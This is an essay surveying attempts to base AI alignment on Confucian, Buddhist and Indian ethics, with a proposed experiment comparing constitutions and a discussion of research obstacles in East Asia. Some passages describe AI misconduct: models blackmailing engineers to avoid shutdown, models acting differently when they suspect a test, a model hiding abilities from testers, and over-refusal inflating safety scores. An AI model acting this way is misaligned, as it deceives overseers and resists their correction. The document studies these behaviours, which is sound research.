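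*PICACO* (2025) steers models towards "Confucianism" by prompting, without training. It defines Confucianism as benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, all of which appear in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. The prompt it produced for Gemini 1.5 Flash includes instructions to respect customs and laws and to avoid divisive language. It makes no provision for disagreement like that of the minister who tells the duke that his plan is wrong. A model that followed the prompt faithfully might behave like Liang Qiuju, the courtier who agreed with everything, and a tester using the same definition would give it a perfect score.

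Two claims about applying Wang Yangming's philosophy to AI need more caution. Wei, an independent researcher, based a system prompt on Wang's idea of innate moral knowledge and reports that it made several Chinese models very hard to manipulate. Wei also designed and ran the attacks, and nobody has replicated the result. Xie writes that the philosopher Harvey Lederman brought Wang's concept of "genuine knowledge" into Claude's design and training, and connects this with Claude's better scores on a test of misconduct. The work Xie cites for Lederman's role dates from 2022, before Anthropic released Claude, so it can't document what went into the training. The better scores also wouldn't show that Wang's concept caused the improvement.

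### Dharma as a rule about staying on topic

The closest precedent that has been put into practice draws on Indian tradition. In *ArGen*, Madan (2025) trained a small Llama model to give medical information according to *ahimsa* (non-harm), *dharma* (duty) and ordinary helpfulness. Madan, who grew up in India, took the first two ideas from texts such as the *Bhagavad Gita*.

Gemini scored each answer on the three principles, and training pushed the model towards higher totals:

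R = P × (λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃) + S

Each R on the right is the score for one principle, and the λ beside it is that score's weight. P falls from 1 towards 0 as an answer strays from medicine, and S subtracts up to 1 point for a serious breach. If a patient asks about a persistent cough and a phone plan, an answer that gives advice on both can lose the whole reward and a further point. The trained model discussed the cough and politely declined to discuss the phone plan.

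On 100 difficult medical scenarios, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an independent judge, the scores changed as follows.

| Principle | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dharma* (staying in scope) | 0.564 | 0.964 | +70.9% |
| *Ahimsa* (non-harm) | 0.772 | 0.812 | +5.2% |
| Helpfulness | 0.595 | 0.551 | −7.4% |
| Combined | 0.636 | 0.795 | +25.0% |

The share of answers that strayed seriously fell from 34% to 4%. These figures are for the best of fifteen saved versions of the model, so a typical one would do a little worse. Gemini's ratings showed a 7.8% rise in helpfulness, but Gemini had also supplied the scores during training, so it would be better to use a different evaluator.

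Nearly all the combined gain came from staying on topic. Madan calls non-harm paramount and in one place gives it the largest weight, but the combined scores match only if staying on topic counts for 40% and non-harm for 30%. In the *Gita*, Krishna urges dharma on Arjuna, a warrior who can't bear to fight his own relatives. The model's version of dharma is a rule against discussing phone plans, which any company might write for its chatbot without drawing on the *Gita*.

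Madan acknowledges that translating philosophical ideas into machine-readable rules is "inherently reductive" and open to oversimplification. Madan also claims no scholarly authority on these traditions and wants communities and scholars to help write future rules. But *ArGen*'s sketch of a Confucian tutor is still reductive. It would turn *ren* into a score for a patient, encouraging tone, although Confucius himself compared a sleepy student to rotten wood. *Li* would become a set of rules about how to address students of different ages.

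### A Confucian, an Aristotelian and a plain constitution

None of these studies compares a Confucian constitution with its closest Western competitor. An experiment could train three copies of one model, one on a Confucian constitution, one on an Aristotelian constitution and one on ordinary advice to be honest, useful and careful. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) provides a template. Its two models were trained with the same data, settings and random seeds, and differed only in their constitutions, one based on principles from a sample of the American public and the other on Anthropic's.

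The three texts should be equally long and detailed. Otherwise, a Confucian model might do better just because its constitution was longer or more detailed. Laukkonen and colleagues' study of Buddhist prompts did not rule this out. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) already includes a control for word count. The experiment should also run in Chinese and English, since *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that a safety instruction can help in one language and do the opposite in another.

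The Aristotelian text needs particular care because Del Pinal and colleagues took theirs from Books I to IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while Aristotle discusses friendship and family in Books VIII and IX. If the designers left those books out, the Confucian model would look distinct only because the Aristotelian text didn't cover parents. Scholars from both traditions should write the texts, and other scholars should then try to identify which is which after the names and technical terms are removed. Del Pinal and colleagues gave a similar task to two language models, which scored each of the four constitutions much higher on its own theory than on the rival one. If scholars couldn't tell the Confucian text from the Aristotelian one, there would be little point in training models on them.

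One set of tests would measure safety and include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on HarmBench. Another would record whether the model accepts, objects to or tries to prevent retraining when it is told that its developers plan to retrain it. The most important set would consist of cases where the theories should lead to different answers.

| Request | Confucian | Aristotelian | Plain |
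|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wants a speech accepting a prize she fully deserves | Gives much of the credit to her teachers and parents | States her achievement plainly, since undue humility is a fault | Asks what tone she would like |
| A man asks whether to go to a big party four months after his mother's death | Asks whether he would feel at ease there, and leans towards no | Considers his grief, his friends and the occasion | Tells him that people grieve in different ways |
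| A man asks whether to report his father for a small theft | Tells him to keep silent and urge his father to return the goods | Weighs what he owes his father against what he owes the city | Explains the law and suggests a lawyer |

These predictions are open to dispute, so scholars should write down the expected answers before anyone runs the models and drop the cases on which members of the same tradition disagree. Judges might also recognize a Confucian model because it mentions ritual, even when it recommends the same action as the others. To prevent this, a separate program could reduce each answer to the action it recommends, and judges could try to match the actions to the constitutions. They would be right one time in three by guessing. If they did no better than that, the Confucian constitution would have changed the model's wording but not the actions it recommends.

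The computing would cost little, far less than the scholars' time. Del Pinal and colleagues estimate that training all their models takes a few hours on one A100 chip, and running the tests takes another five to ten.

### How many prompts the experiment needs

The safety test has to be large enough to detect a realistic difference. Suppose one model fails on 20% of prompts and another on 15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of prompts each model needs:

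n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

By the same calculation, a test with 240 prompts, like the HarmBench test, would reliably detect only a fall from 20% to about 11%. Comparing three constitutions with one another takes three comparisons, and strictly correcting for that raises the number needed to about 1,200 prompts per constitution. Detecting a fall from 20% to 17.5% would take about 3,800. Giving every model the same prompts can reduce these numbers somewhat, but running one prompt five times is not a substitute for running five different prompts.

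Even testing with thousands of prompts would show only how those particular models behave. Two training runs on the same constitution can produce models that behave differently, so researchers need to train several models on each constitution. Otherwise, they could credit a tradition for a good result that was due to chance.

### When the model suspects a test

Capable models often notice that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects this may give the answer it expects the examiner to want. If its constitution has also taught it that the examiner wants Confucian answers, it could recommend mourning and modesty in the test and behave quite differently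 in deployment.

A 7-billion-parameter model like Mistral is convenient for the experiment because it is much less likely to recognise a test than the models that people worry about most. But its results might not hold for those models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that, in fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A newer model might behave well in the same dilemmas because it recognised that they were fictional.

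The *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, describes a petty man who does every kind of wrong when he is alone, then hides it and displays his good side when he meets a gentleman. The gentleman is watchful over himself even in solitude. A Confucian constitution could include this watchfulness as a principle. To test whether it works, researchers could give each model two versions of every task, one that looks like an exam and one copied closely from ordinary use. If the principle worked, the Confucian model's behaviour would differ less between the two versions than the other models' behaviour. A model that recognised both versions as tests would also behave the same way in each, so researchers would need to check records of real use as well, with the users' permission.

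## Obstacles to an independent research programme

A university in Seoul or Chengdu could run the comparison of Confucian, Aristotelian and plain constitutions on its own, because the computing is cheap. A whole programme is harder to sustain, because its scholars need funding that doesn't depend on their conclusions and enough informed readers to catch their mistakes.

### Language and attention

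Zhao Tingyang's warning against alignment is a common example of Chinese work that English-speaking specialists have missed. nfultz makes this complaint about late 2022 to 2025 but gives no citation count. Ding published a translation in 2018, Zhou wrote a review, and Routledge lists an English edition of Zhao's 2022 book, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027). But Ding's translation came out before that period, and Zhou was reviewing a book rather than defending alignment against it. The complaint would be false of English-language work as a whole, but these publications don't refute it for alignment research.

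English-speaking scholars of international relations have argued about Zhao's *tianxia* for years, so language can't be the whole reason. Sinification's *Sinicising AI* describes him as a promoter of a "China school" in that field. An alignment researcher who reads no political philosophy in English is unlikely to read Zhao's. One person who replied to nfultz disliked the argument itself, which seemed to come too close to implying that people deserve to lose power.

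Slow translation still does harm. Ding's summary of the early essay includes a kind of self-destruct bomb for any AI that tries to modify its own program. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, mentions a "Gödel bomb", apparently the same device, and notes that its proposer has abandoned it. Yang's article appeared in a Chinese journal, and only the abstract is in English. A researcher who relied on Ding's summary could therefore waste time refuting an idea that its proposer had already dropped.

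Western ideas reach China much faster than Chinese ideas reach the West. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of AI in January 2026, a WeChat account with millions of followers summarised it the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland sources on four Western essays, and estimates that coverage of the two most popular probably had over a million readers. Di Toro finds that Chinese scholars of AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show little interest in Buddhism or Confucianism. This is an expert's impression, not a citation count, but the sources cited in WeChat articles on AI ethics are consistent with it.

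Career pressures in academia help sustain the imbalance. The leading AI conferences work in English, and a philosopher in Taipei who submits to an English-language journal may have to explain *li* to reviewers who have never met the term. The quickest way is to compare it with a concept in Aristotle, but the comparison can dominate the paper. In 2020 China's ministries told universities to stop rewarding the number of papers in internationally indexed journals and to give more weight to work in Chinese journals. This eases the pressure to publish in English, but scholars who publish in Chinese journals instead lose most foreign readers.

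Choosing what to read is a harder problem than the language barrier. Language models now translate academic Chinese well enough for someone who can't read it to judge whether an article deserves closer study, and Yang and colleagues published their 2026 report in both Chinese and English. But Di Toro found 151 articles on AI ethics from the first half of 2025 in China's main academic database, and a researcher with only an afternoon to spare needs someone to pick out the few that matter.

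### Money and institutions

In 2023, an observer in China knew of only one group there doing technical alignment research, and its founder funded it entirely himself. Much of the online discussion came from expatriates and people abroad who repeated or translated Western ideas.

That description is badly out of date. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Broader counting may explain some of this nearly fourfold increase in two years, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

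The 2024 report identified 11 key research groups. Newer totals would be hard to interpret, because the same people work under several institutional names. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Yi Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists eight affiliations for its 16 authors, and Zeng has five of them. Across the region, governments back the best-known organisations.

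| Place | Main bodies | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; university groups | National and city governments, universities, some companies |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) | The government, through its information technology agency |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute (2024) | The government, through a state electronics research institute |
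| Taiwan | AI Evaluation Center (2023) | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which acts as the national safety institute | Government agencies |

Britain and the United States set up the first national AI safety institutes, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined an international network of them in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's version, the China AI Safety and Development Association, calls itself a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Even without Western funding, a public body in Tokyo can therefore still take its list of tasks from London.

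Chinese grants don't guarantee that research will use Chinese concepts either. The national grant behind Xia's article on value symbiosis was for research on "4E cognition", a mainly Western family of theories about embodied thinking. *Flames* (2023) tested Chinese models with money from a national research programme, the city of Shanghai and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but its subject was value alignment, the idea Xia wants to replace. It is to the state's credit that it funded both sides of this argument.

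Independent researchers have fewer places to apply for funding. EconoTimes reports that Chinese safety groups are concentrated in universities and that broad donation figures don't show how much reaches researchers elsewhere. By comparison, Britain's safety institute gave £27 million to 60 alignment teams in its first round of grants (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). That is also government money, so Western alignment research isn't independent of the state either. The 800 applications came from 42 countries, and a group in Busan or Taichung could apply, but British officials would decide whether its questions were worth funding.

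The technical work in China looks much like Western work. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* describes a 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote with six others. They trace the dangers of advanced AI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that nobody can control. These correspond roughly to the assurance, robustness and specification problems of earlier Western lists. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, based a plan for trustworthy AI on the American computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". When the agent program OpenClaw raised security worries in China, researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group wrote a security framework and the Beijing AI Safety Institute built an audit tool, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

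The Shanghai laboratory's concerns and findings also resembled those of Western researchers in a study of about 20 models, according to the newsletter Import AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the laboratory's testing platform includes Western benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. The two groups may agree because the findings are true, or because using the same benchmarks gives them the same blind spots. Zeng and colleagues' co-alignment is the clearest exception, since it would change the goal of the research.

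Researchers outside the companies also lack evidence. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 models had a published safety result that anyone could match to the model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private. Several of them also let anyone download their models, so a philosopher with a modest grant can train one on Xunzi and publish the results.

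### Training data

*Llama 2* (2023), by Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta, describes an open American model and breaks down its pretraining text by language. English made up 89.7% of the text, Chinese 0.13%, Japanese 0.10% and Korean 0.06%. A Confucian constitution for such a model would have to work on a character formed mostly in English.

But a small share of an enormous collection is still a lot of text. Llama 2 was trained on about two trillion tokens, or fragments of words, so 0.13% would be roughly 2.6 billion. The *Analects* has about 16,000 characters, so even at three tokens per character, more than 50,000 copies would fit. The model is more likely to lack the commentaries, in which scholars disagree about a single line for centuries. Many of these exist only in classical Chinese, which is quite different from the Chinese on modern websites.

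Chinese and Korean developers have already dealt with the imbalance between languages. DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2 says the training data contained about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. The South Korean company Naver trained its HyperCLOVA model in 2021 on 560 billion mainly Korean tokens. A programme in either country could start from a model of this kind, although more Korean text won't by itself make a model Confucian, since the text may be about unrelated subjects.

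Chinese companies also filter the data they collect. Under the standards committee's 2024 document, they should reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. A cautious company might drop an archive of political essays because of a few pages on Tiananmen, and lose a good discussion of Mencius in the same archive.

### What the state pays for

Chinese rulers have long paid for Confucian learning and edited its texts. In 1394 the founder of the Ming dynasty had scholars cut 85 passages from the *Mencius*, including the claim that the people matter most and the ruler least. The full text came back into use within a few decades.

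Xi Jinping has praised philosophy and the social sciences as a basis for Chinese systems of knowledge, according to Sinification, and official events such as the Nishan Forum give Confucian scholars a large audience. This support makes some conclusions easier to publish than others. A philosopher in Jinan could safely design a robot that remonstrates with its owner, but would take a greater risk designing a chatbot that criticises the provincial government, even though the Confucian doctrine of remonstrance was originally about ministers criticising rulers.

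The coverage of the four Western essays suggests where the limits fall. All four mention competition between the United States and China, but only 43% of the sources AI Frontiers examined did. Amodei's essay names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A financial news service translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party, and a recruitment firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Because the original essays are freely accessible in China, AI Frontiers thinks writers and editors probably made these changes themselves.

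The warnings about losing control of AI mostly survived. An engineer who studies deception in models therefore has much more freedom than a philosopher who studies legitimate authority, the main subject of Confucian political thought.

Scientists also have room to disagree before the leadership settles a question. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview from February, Zeng argued that safety should come first, and the newspaper printed the advice that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate* (Lee, 2026) reports that by September, China's foreign ministry was dismissing American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". If Chinese scientists keep arguing publicly for delay after that, it will show that they are free to disagree on this question.

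Western sponsors have interests too. The US Air Force helped pay for the Confucian robots that rebuked people, and it presumably didn't want robots that would rebuke generals. But an American researcher turned down by one sponsor can apply to another and criticise the first in print. The best response to political limits in China may be to do the research elsewhere in East Asia, since a philosopher in Seoul or Taipei can publish a Mencian case against her own government and keep her job.

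### Who counts as East Asian

Supporters of the traditions can create a stereotype of their own. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, David Daokui Li and Shuyu Wu of Tsinghua University contrast a Western philosophy of conquest with a Chinese philosophy of coexistence. They count river engineering as a mark of conquest. Yet Confucians honour Yu the Great, a legendary king who earned his throne by dredging channels to control a flood, and Chinese engineers divided the Min River at Dujiangyan in the third century BCE. The contrast also leaves out Western conservationists such as Leopold.

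In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu criticise attempts to make alignment inclusive by treating groups such as "Western societies" or "Global South users" as if each had one set of preferences. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator on an insecure contract may live in the same country but have different reasons to fear AI. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm. They warn that well-meant talk of cultural values can repeat what Edward Said called Orientalism, in which outsiders describe a people who don't get to speak for themselves.

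Marxism has a stronger official position in China than Confucianism does. Wang Shuixing, in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society*, starts from Marx's claim that the way people produce material goods shapes their politics and thought. On that approach, someone studying how an AI will affect a town should ask who owns the AI before asking about virtues. Several generations of Chinese thinkers have used Marx's ideas in their own arguments, so a programme that left them out would misrepresent Chinese philosophy, even though Marx himself was German.

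East Asian thought also includes liberal and Christian views. In 1958 Mou Zongsan and three other exiled Confucians argued in a manifesto that Chinese culture needed democracy to fulfil its own moral ideals. In South Korea's 2015 census, about 28% of people called themselves Christian and 16% Buddhist. A company that builds a care robot for "Confucian" Koreans may find that some of its users are Christians who mainly want help getting to church.

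The term "East Asian philosophy" can be useful even though it covers a lot of disagreement. "Western philosophy" covers at least as much, and people still find that term useful. The problem arises when engineers treat the name of a region as a specification. Anyone who has read Xunzi can correct a proposal based on his theory of ritual, but critics of a proposal based on "Asian values" have no text to check it against.

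### Philosophy in borrowed categories

Japanese had no word for philosophy as a separate academic subject until the 1870s, when Nishi Amane, who had studied in the Netherlands, popularised *tetsugaku*. Chinese writers adopted the same characters, pronounced *zhexue*. Hu Shi and Feng Youlan, who wrote influential modern histories of Chinese philosophy, both studied at Columbia University. Feng said that writing such a history meant selecting from Chinese learning whatever could be called philosophy in the Western sense. Arguments about human nature fitted that category easily, but instructions for funerals did not, although Confucians thought the two belonged together.

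The same habit appears in recent work on AI. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge of Human–Machine Alignment for DeepSeek"), Xu Yingjin asks how a model could keep the harmless assumptions of different cultures and drop their harmful prejudices. Xu defines a prejudice as an assumption that an agent keeps despite obvious counterexamples, and describes the right balance as an Aristotelian mean, although a Chinese classic, the *Doctrine of the Mean*, covers the same subject. Yang proposes a superintelligence that would shut itself down on command because its highest principle is "humans as ends", a phrase from Kant. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* opens with Kant's plan for perpetual peace.

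These scholars also answer questions that other people set. Zhao's forthcoming English book has a chapter responding to the Berggruen Institute's questions about AI. At a 2025 forum described in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025), Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Marxism listed much the same alignment failures that an alignment student in California would learn about, including reward deception, goals that generalise wrongly, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same resources.

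Mou Zongsan translated Kant's three *Critiques* into Chinese and then argued that Kant was wrong to limit human beings to knowledge of appearances. Mou thought that Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist practice gave people a direct moral insight that Kant had reserved for God. He may have been mistaken, but he used Chinese arguments to correct the Western theory whose categories he had borrowed. Writers on AI who borrow from Kant could do the same. Yang's principle, for instance, would be more distinctive if a Confucian asked which human the machine should treat as an end first when two give it conflicting orders.

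### Whether independence is desirable

Some researchers might want the obstacles removed so that everyone can join a single programme. A good reason to keep separate ones is that people who think alike make the same mistakes. Suppose two teams check a model for a tendency to deceive, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each team's chance of missing it and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both teams fail 9% of the time. If ρ is 0.8, both fail about 26% of the time, and the second team has added very little. Teams that share benchmarks and a list of dangers are closer to that case. A team that began from Xunzi's account of ministers who seize power for the good of the state might test for a kind of disobedience that the others had overlooked.

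Separate teams also cost more. Suppose one joint team with the full budget would miss a given fault 20% of the time, while two smaller teams would each miss it 40% of the time. If the smaller teams' errors were unrelated, both would miss it 16% of the time, slightly less often than the joint team. If the correlation between their errors rose above about 0.17, the joint team would be safer. Independent funding is therefore of limited use for catching errors if the new programme borrows all its questions and tests.

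Legitimacy is another reason for separate research. If a patient in Daegu asks who decided what her hospital's chatbot can keep from her, "Korean doctors and patients, after a public debate" is a better answer than "a company in San Francisco". But a Confucian committee in Beijing would have no more authority over her than the company does. The argument therefore supports local decisions, which could include adopting a rule from abroad.

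The argument for joint work is that AI's dangers cross borders. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, two of whom worked in Beijing, argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that mistrust between regions comes more from misunderstanding than from basic disagreement. They also noted that people can agree on a practical rule for different reasons. For example, a Confucian and a Kantian could both forbid an AI to copy itself to another computer without agreeing on why this is wrong. They recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and holding conferences on different continents.

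The United States and China have since taken a practical step of this kind. Lee writes that in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, though neither agreed to slow down. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security, laboratory leaders in both countries are also becoming more willing to publicly discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence.

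But the 2020 diagnosis of misunderstanding explains less than it did. Many Chinese readers now understand Western arguments about losing control of AI. The Chinese government still rejects a slowdown, as does the American president, and better translation won't remove that conflict of interests.

Li and Wu want much closer cooperation. They propose a "Grand AI Constitution" that would settle the basic character of AI agents for all countries, and a regular convention at which humans would negotiate with AI as an equal. A worldwide ban on the most dangerous systems would be valuable, but giving all AI the same basic character would be the opposite of Hui's technodiversity. If that character were flawed, there would be no AI with a different one to compare it with.

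Researchers can share evidence without sharing a theory. Scholars in Seoul and Oxford could write constitutions for their models separately, publish the answers they expect, and then try to make each other's models fail. But if a laboratory in Hangzhou found that its model was hiding abilities from testers, it should tell the others that day. They could argue later about whether the model had broken a rule or failed in its role.
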